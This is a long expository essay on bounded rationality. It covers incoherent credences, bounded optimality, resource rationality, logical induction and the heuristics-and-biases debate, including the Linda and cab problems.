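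The theorem of second best doesn't refute every version of approximation. Schwarz, in *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best*, points out that it covers quantities that trade off against each other and whose value depends on one another, as the value of more output depends on whether it pollutes. Schwarz finds it plausible that the best situation we can reach is also the closest to the ideal if we describe situations by what is good in itself and more of each good is always better. The factory example fits this suggestion, because the monopoly's results are closer to the ideal than those of competition, even though the monopoly meets fewer conditions. If customers had to pay for the pollution, the price would be 7 and four of them would buy, as under the monopoly.

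For belief, this suggests measuring closeness by accuracy instead of coherence. A closer agent is then better off by definition. But the trader can't use this measure on Friday, because she doesn't yet know whether it will rain on Saturday. She has to rely on what her evidence leads her to expect, which can favour incoherent beliefs.

### An agent with one credence it cannot change

Daoust, in *Imperfection, Accuracy, and Structural Rationality*, gives the example of Anna, who knows that a claim has a 60% chance of being true but can't get her credence in it below 0.8. She is free to choose her credence that the claim is false. If she chooses 0.2, she is coherent and her expected error is 0.56. Choosing 0.4, which fits what she knows, makes her incoherent but lowers her expected error to 0.52. Daoust concludes that she should choose 0.4.

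This is consistent with Staffel's theorem, which shows that a better position exists but not that Anna can reach it. Credences of 0.7 and 0.3 would be more accurate than 0.8 and 0.4 whether or not the claim is true, but they aren't open to her.

Incoherence can even save Anna money. With credences of 0.8 in the claim and 0.4 in its negation, she will pay 1.20 for a pair of tickets that is sure to return 1, so she loses 0.20. If her second credence is 0.2 instead, she is coherent and nobody can guarantee her a loss. But a bookmaker who knows the chances can sell her a ticket on the claim worth 0.60 for 0.80, and buy a ticket against it worth 0.40 from her for 0.20. She then loses 0.40 on average, twice as much as when she was incoherent.

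Daoust is arguing against the philosopher Alex Worsnip, who holds that people should treat incoherent combinations of attitudes as off-limits when they deliberate, much as they should rule out planning both to drink and to drive. Worsnip could answer that Anna is obliged to be coherent, but that accuracy outweighs this obligation. Daoust replies that we usually still feel the pull of an outweighed obligation, as when we break a promise to avoid telling a lie, and that Anna has no reason to feel any pull towards 0.2. This reply isn't very strong, because it depends on how people feel, and Daoust admits that it is inconclusive.

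Another possible answer is that only the deliberations of perfect agents matter. Daoust gives the example of someone who ought to phone his grandmother to say he will visit on Sunday, and then visit her. If he knows he is too lazy to go, he shouldn't phone, because the call is worth making only if he visits and would otherwise just disappoint her. Daoust thinks the demand for coherence similarly can't be separated from the demand to have reasonable credences.

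The argument is convincing for an agent that really can't lower the first credence. It doesn't apply to someone who could lower it with some effort, because credences of 0.6 and 0.4 would be better than either of Anna's options. Anna is better off incoherent only because she then keeps one credence that fits her evidence, when she can't have two.

### Procedures that avoid incoherence

People mostly get their credences and preferences from habits and heuristics rather than choosing them one at a time. Thorstad's *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition* argues that the heuristics that best avoid incoherence often give worse results.

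Thorstad's main example is buying a car. One simple rule is to compare automatic cars by price and look at safety only if the prices are equal. This rule never produces circular preferences, but it always picks the cheapest automatic, however dangerous it is. A better rule is to compare safety whenever the prices differ by less than $1,000.

| | Car A | Car B | Car C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $19,000 | $18,600 | $17,800 |
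| Safety rating | 4 stars | 2.5 stars | 1 star |

Under the second rule, the buyer picks A over B and B over C, because each pair is close in price but far apart in safety. But A costs $1,200 more than C, so the buyer picks C over A, which makes the preferences circular. The buyer could restore coherence by returning to the first rule, but would then end up with the one-star car even when a much safer one cost only slightly more. Weighing everything about every car would also avoid the circularity, but would often take too much time and effort.

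An agent that uses several methods has more ways to make conflicting choices. Suppose a shopper carefully compares two cereals, chooses the muesli, and then buys it every week out of habit. The muesli boxes gradually get smaller and more expensive. One day the shopper compares the cereals again and switches to granola, although neither has changed since the week before. A shopper who applied one crude rule every week, such as buying whichever tastes better, would never reverse a choice in this way, but would keep buying the shrinking muesli.

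The cereal case is weaker than the car case because it is doubtful that preferences have to agree from one week to the next. Thorstad replies that this isn't an ordinary change of mind, since the shopper's tastes haven't changed and no new information has arrived. He also cites findings that people are more prone to incoherence than many other animals. The trend extends to plants, in which nobody has credibly documented incoherence, but their coherence is no great achievement because they represent so little that could conflict.

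Staffel's theorem doesn't rule out such a trade-off, because it compares one set of credences with another, whereas Thorstad compares the procedures that produce them. A procedure that guarantees coherence may produce credences quite different from those a person would otherwise have had, because it doesn't just move those credences to the nearest coherent point. The trader, for example, could end up at 0.1 and 0.9. Thorstad's examples show how this can happen, and he claims it happens often, but he doesn't measure how often.

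Defenders of coherence could say that rationality still requires it, even if it isn't something an agent should always pursue, but they would have to explain why anyone should want to be rational in that sense. Or they could weigh coherence against accuracy, which requires some principle for comparing the two. A more modest proposal is to choose a procedure for its results and then apply it as coherently as possible. Thorstad doesn't oppose this, although he doubts that coherence should have complete priority even when applying the procedure. The car buyer could follow this proposal by keeping the better rule and comparing the three cars more carefully on noticing the circle.

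### From a ranking to advice

Staffel intends her theory to evaluate people's credences, and says it can't by itself tell them how to change their minds. Jackson finds this disappointing because the theory is for imperfect thinkers, who would like to use it.

Closeness to the ideal may be unstable even as a ranking. Babic, in *Approximate Coherentism and Luck*, describes two incoherent people who toss a coin and revise their credences about its bias in the same way. The person who was less coherent before the toss remains so if the coin lands heads, but becomes the more coherent of the two if it lands tails. Babic objects that a verdict on someone's rationality shouldn't depend on a coin toss. The objection assumes that incoherent people should update by a version of the usual rule that preserves their incoherence. De Bona and Staffel (2021), in *Updating Incoherent Credences*, note that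 the usual rule isn't defined for incoherent credences, and they propose a different test for updating plans that covers both coherent and incoherent agents. The objection may therefore count against Babic's version of the rule rather than the ranking.

Approximating the ideal is good advice for someone in the trader's original position. She has noticed the conflict, can change both credences and has no evidence that favours one over the other, so moving towards 0.5 and 0.5 is sure to help. If she does have such evidence, she should first work out what it supports, and her credences will become coherent as a result. The advice is misleading when she can't correct one of the credences, or when she could avoid such conflicts only by adopting a cruder way of thinking. In those cases, she has to compare her available options by their likely results rather than by their distance from the ideal.

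## How can the best that a limited agent can do be defined?

A limited agent chooses how long to think as well as what to do, and thinking takes time and effort. An exact standard of bounded rationality therefore has to specify what the agent is choosing between, which might be actions, trains of thought or whole programs. It also has to specify how much to deduct from the value of the result for the thinking.

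### Good's principle

I. J. Good, the statistician who imagined an accomplice who knows the digit of π, proposed deducting the cost of thinking from the utility of its result. He called the ordinary ideal type I rationality. In 1971 he defined type II rationality as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". (According to Wheeler, the name "Good's Principle" sometimes refers to a different idea, that one should never turn down free information.)

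Type II rationality is hard to disagree with but also hard to apply. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), discuss Good's own example of chess. Suppose a computer has three minutes per move. It can't examine every line of play, so a type II player examines whichever positions will lead it to the best move in that time. But finding those positions may take far longer than three minutes. Good suggested a fairly simple rule for picking positions, though it falls well short of the best possible selection. Russell and Subramanian don't see how a type II player could justify using such a rule if only the present move counts, since a better selection exists.

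### Choosing a program instead of a move

Their solution is to judge the agent's program rather than its individual decisions. A program has to handle every situation it will meet, so the best one may well include a quick rule that sometimes chooses badly. They call an agent bounded-optimal if no other program would do better on the same machine in the same environment, and compare this standard with three older ones.

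| Standard | What it requires | A chess computer that meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect rationality | The best action at every moment | Finds the best move without using any time |
| Calculative rationality | Eventually finding the action that was best when thinking began | Finds the best move, but may take 10⁵⁰ times too long |
| Metalevel rationality (their reading of Good's type II) | The best combination of thinking and acting for each decision | Examines exactly the positions worth examining, and needs no time to pick them |
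| Bounded optimality | The best program that the machine can run | Scores as many points in tournaments as any program could on that computer |

In symbols, a perfectly rational agent has

f* = the f, among all possible functions, with the highest V(f, E)

while a bounded-optimal agent has

l* = the l, among the programs that M can run, with the highest V(l, M, E)

Here f is a complete list of responses, one for everything the agent might have perceived so far. E is the set of environments it may face, each with a probability. M is the agent's machine, and V is the resulting average utility. The formulas differ mainly in what they search through. The first formula's search includes responses that no machine could produce in time. A program that follows every line of play to its end would choose perfect moves, but it would still be computing when its clock ran out, so it doesn't produce f*.

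Some program always meets the second standard. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold only a finite number of programs (a number with about 20 million digits), so at least one of them must have the best average result in tournaments. Russell and Subramanian count Neyman's theorem on cooperation as a result of the same kind, with a limit on memory instead of speed.

### Sorting the mail

They also wanted to show that one can sometimes find the best program and prove it is the best. Their example is a machine that sorts letters into bins by postcode. It has several neural networks for reading postcodes, and the more accurate ones take longer. When the next letter arrives, the machine must sort the current one using the answer of the most accurate network that has finished. If none has finished, it rejects the current letter.

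Imagine a fast network that takes 2 seconds and is right 60% of the time, and a slow one that takes 6 seconds and is right 90% of the time. The table gives the share of letters that go to the right bin.

| Program | Next letter comes after exactly 7 seconds | Next letter comes at a random moment within 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Fast network only | 60% | 0.8 × 60% = 48% |
| Slow network only | 90% | 0.4 × 90% = 36% |
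| Fast network, then slow | 60% | 0.6 × 60% + 0.2 × 90% = 54% |

If the deadline is known to be 7 seconds, the machine should run only the slow network, because running the fast one first would leave too little time. If the next letter may come at any moment, it should run the fast one first so that it has an answer ready. Russell and Subramanian proved general versions of both results. The best program for a known deadline is always the most accurate network that finishes in time. When the deadline is uncertain, the best program may be a sequence of networks, each more accurate than the last, and Russell and Subramanian give a method for finding the best sequence.

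In a simulation with 40 networks, the best sequence did about 7% better than the best single network, with no extra computing power, when letters came at the ideal rate of six a minute. The advantage grew as arrival times became less predictable. These results are for one idealised machine. Russell and Subramanian expect strict bounded optimality to be hard to achieve once designers can choose from a larger range of programs.

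### What the designer has to do

The sorting machine never considers how long it should think, because its designer decided that in advance. The designer needed to know the accuracy and speed of every network and how often letters arrive, and had to do a calculation that the machine didn't have time for. So bounded optimality moves the problem of deciding how to decide from the agent to the designer.

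This is often worthwhile. If a correctly sorted letter is worth one cent, running both networks instead of just the fast one gains 0.06 cents per letter when arrival times are random. That gain would cover a designer's $2,000 fee for working this out after about 3.3 million letters. But a person who faces an unfamiliar decision once has neither a designer nor millions of repetitions to justify the design work.

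Designers also have to choose which environments to include in E, just as they have to choose which of an agent's limits to hold fixed, and the choice of E can greatly affect how an agent is judged. If E contains only Savage's bet on a single digit of π, the best program prints the right digit. Any computer could run that program, so every other program falls short, including one that sensibly guesses. With that E, bounded optimality is as strict a standard as ideal rationality. It is a more reasonable standard if E includes bets on more digits than the program can store.

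Russell and Subramanian propose a weaker standard that makes the designer's job easier. Roughly, a program meets it if, on a machine faster by some fixed factor, it would do at least as well as any other program on the original machine. Under this standard, one program can handle any deadline. It runs as if it had 1 second, then 2, then 4, then 8, and so on, and keeps the best answer so far. Suppose a program built for a particular deadline would have an answer after t seconds. The all-purpose program's first long enough run lasts less than 2t seconds, and all its runs up to and including that one total less than 4t, so on a machine four times as fast it is never behind the program built for that deadline.

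### Benefit minus cost

The cognitive scientists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths applied the same idea to human minds. Their standard, resource rationality, has a separate term for the cost of thinking. In simplified notation, a resource-rational mind uses

h* = the h, among the procedures that brain B can run, with the highest E[utility of the result] − E[cost of running h]

where E[…] is the average over the situations the mind is likely to meet. The cost includes time and mental effort. Getting the answer late can matter more than getting it slightly wrong. An essay on the website Edge mentions someone deciding whether to pull a pedestrian out of the path of a car, for whom a decision is of little use after the first few seconds.

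In *Resource Rationality*, Icard (2023) writes the formula as V(π) = U(π) − C(π), where π is a program, and calls a program resource-rational to the degree that V is high. An agent can therefore do well by this standard without being the best. Icard describes two ways of handling the cost. One is to assign a cost to each operation, such as retrieving a memory. The other is to exclude any program that needs more resources than the agent has and ignore differences in cost among the rest, which avoids assigning costs that may be impossible to measure. Simon's satisficing then becomes a special case in which all programs that guarantee reaching the threshold count as equally good.

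Suppose a driver is choosing between two roads home. Her experience as a whole makes it 70% likely that the coast road will be faster today. An ideal agent always takes the coast road and is right 70% of the time. The driver can't add up all her experience, but she can recall one past trip at random and take whichever road was faster that day. She has a 70% chance of recalling a day that favoured the coast road, so her overall probability of being right is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58.

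She could also recall three trips and follow the majority. At least two of them favour the coast road with probability 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784, so she takes it that often. She is then right with probability 0.784 × 0.7 + 0.216 × 0.3, or about 0.614. The table subtracts the effort of recalling each trip, measured as a percentage of what she gains by choosing the right road.

| Trips recalled | Chance of being right | Less 1.5% per trip | Less 2% per trip |
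|---|---|---|---|
| None (toss a coin) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| One | 58% | 56.5% | 56% |
| Three | 61.4% | 56.9% | 55.4% |
| Five | 63.5% | 56% | 53.5% |

Going from one trip to three raises accuracy by 3.36 percentage points but takes two more acts of recall, so one trip is better than three when the effort of each extra act of recall outweighs 1.68% of the stake. A very hasty method can therefore be the better one even though it is 12 percentage points less accurate than the ideal.

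But she may be able to do better than recalling one trip. Suppose she recalls two trips and goes on to a third only if they disagree, which happens 42% of the time. She reaches the same decisions as someone who always recalls three, but recalls only 2.42 on average. If each recalled trip takes away 2 percentage points, she is left with 56.5%, compared with 56% if she recalls one trip. Her result remains better until each trip takes away about 2.4 points. Whether one trip is the resource-rational number therefore depends on whether her mind can run this slightly more complicated procedure.

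Lieder and Griffiths use the approach to explain how some well-known errors, such as anchoring, result from limited resources. The approach is also useful to engineers and economists. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) presents a class of models in which an agent's memory is part of the optimization problem, so the modeller can account for the resources needed to form memories.

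### The regress

Working out that recalling one trip is better than recalling three when the effort of recalling each exceeds 1.68% requires knowing the 70% figure. If the driver knew it, she wouldn't have to recall any trips. The threshold would be about 0.12% if her experience favoured one road by only 55% to 45%, and about 2.9% if it did so by 90% to 10%. She could try to estimate the figure first, but that takes effort too, and she would have to decide how much effort to put into it.

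Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, illustrates this regress with someone deciding how much to save for retirement. At the lowest level, she chooses a sum of money. One level up, she chooses a way of choosing the sum, such as copying a colleague or building a spreadsheet. Above that, she chooses how to choose among these methods, and so on without end. Each level seems to improve on the one below it in the same way, by including time and effort that the lower level left out. But once the description has many levels, the problem it describes is no longer one that a limited agent could face.

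Some economists accept the endless series and try to solve all of it at once. Thorstad mentions Philippe Mongin's result that a solution exists only if the agent's way of deliberating leads to the same action whatever the world is like. Deliberating that way would usually be irrational, because it ignores the evidence. Jon Elster's answer was to stop at some level and settle for something good enough (satisficing). Thorstad objects that an agent who stops thinking has no guarantee of doing well enough. Satisficing also requires a threshold, and choosing one can take further thought.

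Icard replies that the formula for resource rationality is used to assess an agent from outside. The driver doesn't have to consider it or try to maximise anything. If recalling one trip gives the best balance, she does well by recalling one, even if only from habit. When thinking about how to think would take more effort than it is worth, she does better by the formula if she skips it.

This removes the contradiction that Savage feared but makes the standard less useful to the person it judges. Icard acknowledges research by Iris van Rooij and colleagues showing that finding the best strategy for limited resources is often as hard as solving the original task. Later work by some of the same researchers suggests that evolution would also have trouble finding it. A resource-rational procedure may therefore exist that neither people nor natural selection can find.

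### Good procedures that produce bad choices

Even a procedure that best balances benefit against time and effort will sometimes lead to a poor choice. If recalling one trip is the best the driver can do, she will still choose the worse road, judged by all her experience, three times in ten. Thorstad describes a traveller who books the first hotel room that costs under $150, is within five miles of a conference, has at least three stars and includes breakfast. She turns down an excellent $100 room because it is six miles away, and ends up in a barely acceptable one for nearly $150. She would probably change her mind if someone pointed this out.

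The economist Frank Knight wrote in 1921 that when thinking takes more time and effort than it is worth, it is rational to be irrational. Most philosophers would like to avoid saying this. One way to avoid it is to judge behaviour by the deliberation behind it, as Simon did, which makes the hotel booking rational after all.

Thorstad thinks this hides real mistakes. When told that a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and that the bat costs $1 more than the ball, many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents. It costs 5 cents. There is evidence that people sense the risk of error when they answer, and checking every quick answer would be exhausting, so it may be rational for them to accept most without checking. If we extend Simon's view to the choice of how to think, the answer of 10 cents would be rational too. It seems more accurate to say that these people managed their thinking sensibly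 but reasoned badly about the ball.

Another option is to lower the standard for actions, so that any good enough choice counts as rational. Thorstad objects that a woman selling her house could then rationally turn down a higher price, even if accepting it would cause no delay, risk or trouble. Even if she didn't need the extra money, she could give it to charity. People also usually take back their errors when they discover them, rather than defending them as good enough.

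Thorstad's own solution is to judge each level separately by the same rule. An action is rational if no other available action has higher expected utility, and a way of deciding is rational if no other available way has higher expected utility. The time and effort of thinking count only in the second judgment, because the traveller has already done her thinking by the time she books a room. Her booking was therefore irrational, even though she reached it by a rational way of deciding. Knight's paradox disappears because no single thing is both rational and irrational. Thorstad adds that the judgment of the way of deciding deserves at least as much emphasis as the judgment of the action. If a mother overwhelmed by urgent problems takes out a loan that she can't repay, the fact that she divided her attention as well as anyone could affects what others owe her.

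He applies the same separation to the regress. An agent faces a problem only at the levels where it has options. People probably have options only at the first few levels, and each of those levels normally has a best option. They don't need to solve all the levels at once. They also don't need elaborate theories of their own thinking, since a feeling that an answer is wrong can be enough to make them check it.

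This is a convincing answer to the worry that the regress leaves nothing for a limited agent to do, but it doesn't help an agent find the best option at any level. It also commits a defender of bounded rationality to judging actions by a standard that ignores the time and effort that thinking takes. That standard is much closer to ideal rationality than the one Simon wanted. And it requires a definition of expected utility for agents that haven't worked out what follows from their evidence. If Savage's bettor names 3 when the digit is 7, we can call her action irrational only after deciding whether her credence in 7 should be 1 or 0.1.

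### Credences about unproved mathematics

*Logical Induction*, by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues (2016), offers a standard for such credences. It treats a reasoner's credences as market prices. Each mathematical claim has a ticket that pays 1 if the claim is true, and the ticket's price on a given day is the reasoner's credence in the claim that day. A slow process of proof settles more and more of the claims. Computer programs trade the tickets, and a trader counts as efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days. A trader exploits the market if it can make unlimited profits over time while risking no more than a fixed sum. A reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficient trader can exploit its prices.

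This is a Dutch book argument in which the bookmakers have limits too. Suppose there is an endless list of claims, each that a particular very remote digit of π is 7. If the reasoner always prices the tickets at 0.20, a trader can sell one each day and pay out about one time in ten, making 0.10 a day on average. If the price is 0.10, a trader can profit only by finding a pattern in the digits or computing them, and no efficient program is likely to do either for sufficiently remote digits. So a logical inductor's credences settle at about 0.1, like those of Savage's bettor.

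Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a logical inductor's credences become coherent in the limit, and that if an efficient program can generate a series of theorems, the inductor can learn to trust them well before it has seen the proofs. Their paper includes an algorithm that meets the standard but is far too slow to use. A more serious weakness is that the standard concerns only the long run. A reasoner could have absurd credences for the first million days and still be a logical inductor. So the standard can't settle whether the bettor is rational to have a credence of 0.1 on the day of her bet.

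*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, by Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer (2023), extends this approach from belief to choice. An agent faces a series of decisions and has access to many simple rules, each of which recommends an option and predicts the reward. The agent must keep testing any efficient rule that predicts more reward than the agent expects to get, unless the rewards in those tests fall further and further behind the rule's predictions. The agent also must not keep expecting more reward, on average, than it gets.

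For example, an agent might repeatedly choose between a sure reward of 2 and a reward of 10 for correctly naming a digit of π. One rule is to always say 7, with a predicted reward of 10. When the agent tries this rule, it earns about 1 on average, so it stops relying on the rule and takes the sure 2. If the digits are early enough in π for another rule to compute them in time, that rule's predicted reward of 10 is accurate, and the agent learns to follow it. The agent never needs to assign a probability to a mathematical claim.

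This agent also doesn't have to suppose anything impossible, unlike one that follows functional decision theory. It only keeps records of what it received when it followed each rule, which works even when other agents are predicting its choices. But it needs many trials, and a hitchhiker facing death in the desert for the first time has no records to consult.

### Can any efficient program meet the Bayesian standard?

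Liu (2026), in *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing*, proves under standard assumptions in computer science that faster computers and cleverer programs will not remove the need to make exceptions for limited agents, even in a very basic task. A defender of the ideal might hope that they would. In this task, the agent knows the possible states of the world, their prior probabilities, the utility of each action and exactly how the world produces signals. It only has to choose the action with the highest expected utility given the signal it receives.

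To see how this can be hard, imagine a weather station that randomly marks each of 30 claims true or false, then checks whether a complicated logical formula comes out true. The station then turns on a red light, in a way that is evidence of rain if the formula is true and of dry weather if it is false. An engineer has adjusted these two ways of turning on the light so that someone who sees it should take an umbrella exactly when the formula is true for more than half of all possible markings. Thirty claims already give about a billion markings.

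Liu's proof uses signals of this kind. Call a program efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the problem. If no efficient program can always tell whether a formula is true in more than half of its cases, then, unless one action is best in every state, no efficient program can always make the best choice. The result holds even with only two possible signals.

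Accepting an approximate answer helps less than one might expect. Suppose taking an umbrella is worth 10 in rain and 6 in dry weather, and going without is worth 2 in rain and 10 in dry weather. A person who ignores the signal and always takes the umbrella gets at least 60% of the highest expected utility after any signal. Liu proves that if P ≠ NP (roughly, if some puzzles whose solutions are easy to check are hard to solve), no efficient program that always gives the same answer to the same problem can guarantee any higher percentage.

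An agent can be guaranteed better results if it accepts doing badly after a few signals as long as it does well on average. If rain is 50% likely, always taking the umbrella earns 8 on average, or 80% of what a person who knew the weather would earn. When a signal can take an enormous number of forms, no efficient program can guarantee a higher share of the best possible average, given a stronger assumption. When the number of forms is manageable, the agent can do better by sampling. It simulates how signals arise in each kind of weather and picks the action that would have done best in the simulated cases that match the signal it received. With enough simulations, this is very likely to come within any chosen margin of the best average, however small.

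These results concern the worst case, and many real signals are easy to interpret. Liu mentions that signals may be harder to interpret when the sender wants them to be, as when a company designs a disclosure that investors will struggle to use. The results are consistent with the definition of bounded optimality, which already requires a machine's best program to be one that the machine can run in time. They imply that on difficult enough problems of this kind, even the best efficient program will sometimes make a choice that is a mistake by the Bayesian standard.

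## Are the mistakes people make in experiments irrational?

Psychologists have collected hundreds of problems that are far easier than Liu's but that most people still get wrong. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky started the collection in the early 1970s. Whether these mistakes show that people are irrational depends on what the participants were doing and on the standard used to judge them.

### The cab and the witness

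A cab hits someone at night and drives off. In that city 85% of the cabs are Green and 15% are Blue. A witness says the cab was Blue. The court tests him in similar light, on equal numbers of Blue and Green cabs, and he names the right colour 80% of the time. How likely is it that the cab was Blue?

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kahneman and Tversky put versions of this question to several hundred people, and the typical answer was 80%. This differs from the answer you get by counting the cabs.

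| Out of 100 cabs | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|
| Witness would say "Blue" | 12 | 17 |
| Witness would say "Green" | 3 | 68 |

The witness would call 29 cabs Blue, and only 12 of those are Blue, so the probability that the cab was Blue is 12/29, or about 41%. The answer of 80% would be right if the city had as many Blue cabs as Green ones, so people who give it seem to ignore the base rate, which is how common each kind of cab is.

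Some critics think the experimenters made the mistake. Gigerenzer (1996), in *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics*, complains that Kahneman and Tversky picked a formula first and never asked how witnesses behave. The court tested the witness in the problem on equal numbers of Blue and Green cabs. On the street, a witness who knows that Blue cabs are rare may say "Blue" only when he is fairly sure. Suppose he then says it of 40% of Blue cabs and 3% of Green ones. Out of 100 cabs, 15 of them Blue, he would say "Blue" of 6 Blue cabs and about 2.6 Green ones, so he would be right about 70% of the time when he says "Blue".

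This shows that 41% is not the only defensible answer. But participants often repeat the witness's test score, which suggests that they didn't reach 80% by thinking about witnesses.

Doctors face the same problem with medical tests. Gigerenzer (1991), in *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear*, describes a question researchers asked 60 students and staff at Harvard Medical School. A disease affects one person in 1,000, and 5% of healthy people test positive. What is the chance that someone who tests positive has the disease? Nearly half said 95%, and only 18% gave the expected answer of about 2%. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby later asked Stanford students how many people out of 1,000 would test positive and how many of those would be ill. With this wording, 76% answered correctly, compared with 12% for the original. When students first marked the people on a grid of squares, 92% answered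 correctly.

*How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, 1995) argues that people do better with counts than with percentages because counts require less computation. With counts, one sick person and 50 healthy ones test positive, so the chance that someone who tests positive is sick is 1 in 51. With percentages, people have to calculate 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.05), assuming the test never misses a case. A defender of ideal rationality can reply that both versions have the same answer, so anyone whose answer changes with the wording got at least one wrong. By a bounded standard, it matters that the percentage version takes much more work and that people rarely encountered percentages before modern times.

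But counts don't always help. *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1996) describes an experiment in which people diagnosed 250 imaginary patients from their symptoms and learned after each one whether they were right. One disease was three times as common as the other. When participants then estimated how often patients with a given symptom had the rare disease, they answered as if the two diseases were equally common, even though they had seen every case themselves and the question was about frequencies. Kahneman and Tversky summarize the whole literature as showing that people give base rates too little weight but don't ignore them.

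### Linda

The most famous problem on the list describes Linda, who is 31, single, bright and outspoken. She has a degree in philosophy, and as a student she cared about discrimination and marched against nuclear power. Participants judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement.

Of the 142 students Tversky and Kahneman asked, 85% said Linda was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. But every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so being a feminist bank teller can't be more probable. Tversky and Kahneman think people judge by representativeness, or how well Linda matches their picture of each kind of person. She seems nothing like a bank teller and a little more like a feminist one.

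The psychologist Klaus Fiedler asked instead how many of 100 women like Linda are bank tellers, and how many are bank tellers and active feminists. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that this cut the error rate from 77% to 27%. Other accounts of the same experiments give different figures. Gigerenzer's table shows drops from 91% to 22% and from 83% to 17% for Linda. *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited* (Hertwig and Gigerenzer, 1999) gives averages over several similar problems, which dropped from 73% to 23% in one experiment and from 70% to 25% in the other. All of these drops are large, but other researchers found a drop only from 85% to 81% in their study.

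Gigerenzer's first explanation of the fall is philosophical. Many statisticians hold that probabilities are long-run frequencies, so the laws of probability don't apply to one particular woman and nothing people say about her can break them. This is a weak defence of the participants, because few of them hold that view and people constantly have to act on single events, as when a patient wants to know whether this operation will work.

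His second explanation is better. "Probable" has several ordinary meanings, including "plausible". An experimenter who describes Linda presumably wants people to use the description, which is irrelevant if "probable" has its mathematical meaning. Hertwig and Gigerenzer asked 18 students to explain "probability" in the problem to someone with poor German. Only 7 of their 39 paraphrases were mathematical, and 12 of the 15 students who made the error gave no mathematical paraphrase. When 20 other students paraphrased "frequency", 54 of their 55 paraphrases were mathematical, and none of those students made the error.

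They also kept the word "probable" but first asked how typical Linda was of each group. That question gives the description of Linda a use, so people no longer need to read "probable" as "typical". The error rate fell from 88% to 59%, and from 82% to 27% among students who were thinking aloud.

Kahneman and Tversky explain the drop in errors differently. They had found it themselves in 1983, with a question about a health survey. They think that asking for a count makes it easy to see that one group lies inside the other, so people correct for a mistaken impression that they still have. On this reading, the frequency question is a hint, and the high error rate without it shows how people normally judge.

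Whichever explanation is right, part of the fall occurs because people make fewer errors when they estimate than when they rank. Fiedler's participants ranked probabilities but estimated frequencies. Hertwig and Gigerenzer attribute about 30 percentage points of the typical 70-point fall to this difference.

The ambiguity of "probable" can't explain all the errors either. When Tversky and Kahneman asked students which statement they would bet on to win $10, 56% still chose the feminist bank teller. When they reworded the first statement to say that Linda was a bank teller whether or not she was a feminist, 57% still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely. They also showed people two arguments, one that Linda resembles a feminist bank teller more than a bank teller, and one that every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. 65% preferred the first. One participant, after accepting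 the rule, said they had thought the experimenters only wanted an opinion.

### An experiment designed by opponents

In a further test, Kahneman and Tversky asked one group how many women like Linda are bank tellers and another group how many are "bank tellers and active feminists". The second group gave the higher number. Nobody saw both questions, so nobody could get a hint from comparing them. Hertwig replied that "and" can add groups together, as in "we invited friends and colleagues", so the second group might have counted all the bank tellers plus all the feminists.

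Kahneman and Hertwig then agreed to test this together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) compared the old phrase with one that Hertwig thought nobody could misread, "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement". Hertwig predicted that the effect would vanish with the new phrase, and Kahneman predicted that it would remain. The table gives the average estimates of how many out of 100 women like Linda fit each of three descriptions. Each participant judged only one description.

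| What else participants judged | Bank tellers | Old phrase | Hertwig's phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| One other occupation | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| Nothing | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
| Five other descriptions | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |

Kahneman predicted the results of the first and third experiments correctly and Hertwig those of the second, a split neither had expected. Kahneman suggested that people read a phrase more carefully when they judge it alone, while comparing it with other descriptions encourages them to judge by resemblance. Hertwig pointed out that the extra descriptions mainly lowered the estimates for bank tellers, so an experimenter could produce or remove the effect by choosing which descriptions to include. They agreed that comparison matters and that ambiguity explains only part of the effect.

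Even for these results, whether anyone made a mistake depends on the standard we apply. Gigerenzer argues that such a comparison can't reveal inconsistency, because no participant gave two conflicting answers. Nobody, then, has violated the standard of coherence. But there can't be more feminist bank tellers than bank tellers, so at least one group's average must be wrong, unless its members misread the question. Somebody therefore made a mistake by the standard of accuracy, though we can't tell who.

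*On the Conjunction Fallacy in Probability Judgment* reports a series of experiments on the Linda problem in which small rewards for the right answer lowered the error rate. The rate fell much further when participants could consult each other, especially in groups of three. The experimenters doubt that the error matters much for real economic decisions, in which people often have both money at stake and someone to ask.

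### What the two schools disagree about

Kahneman and Tversky regard heuristics as useful and never held that people are simply stupid. They study errors partly to learn how the mind works, as vision scientists study optical illusions. They also deny that they judge everyone by one narrow theory of probability. By their count, only two of the twelve biases in their best-known article concern the probability of a single event, though Gigerenzer counted five of thirteen. Many of the others are errors of fact, such as misjudging how many African countries belong to the United Nations.

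Gigerenzer argues that a rule such as "the whole is at least as probable as the part" is not a standard of good reasoning until one has worked out what the question means. He also objects that "representativeness" is a label rather than a theory. Researchers can say that people who give base rates too little weight judged by resemblance, and that people who give them too much weight started from the base rate and adjusted too little. Gigerenzer wants exact models that predict when people will make mistakes.

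Gigerenzer's work on overconfidence shows how much the standards can differ. In one experiment, 80 people answered questions such as which of two cities is larger. Their average confidence in an answer was 67%, but only 52% of the answers were right. After each set of 50 questions, they also estimated how many they had got right. These estimates averaged 52%, close to the true figure of 53%. Gigerenzer concludes that the overconfidence disappeared in these estimates.

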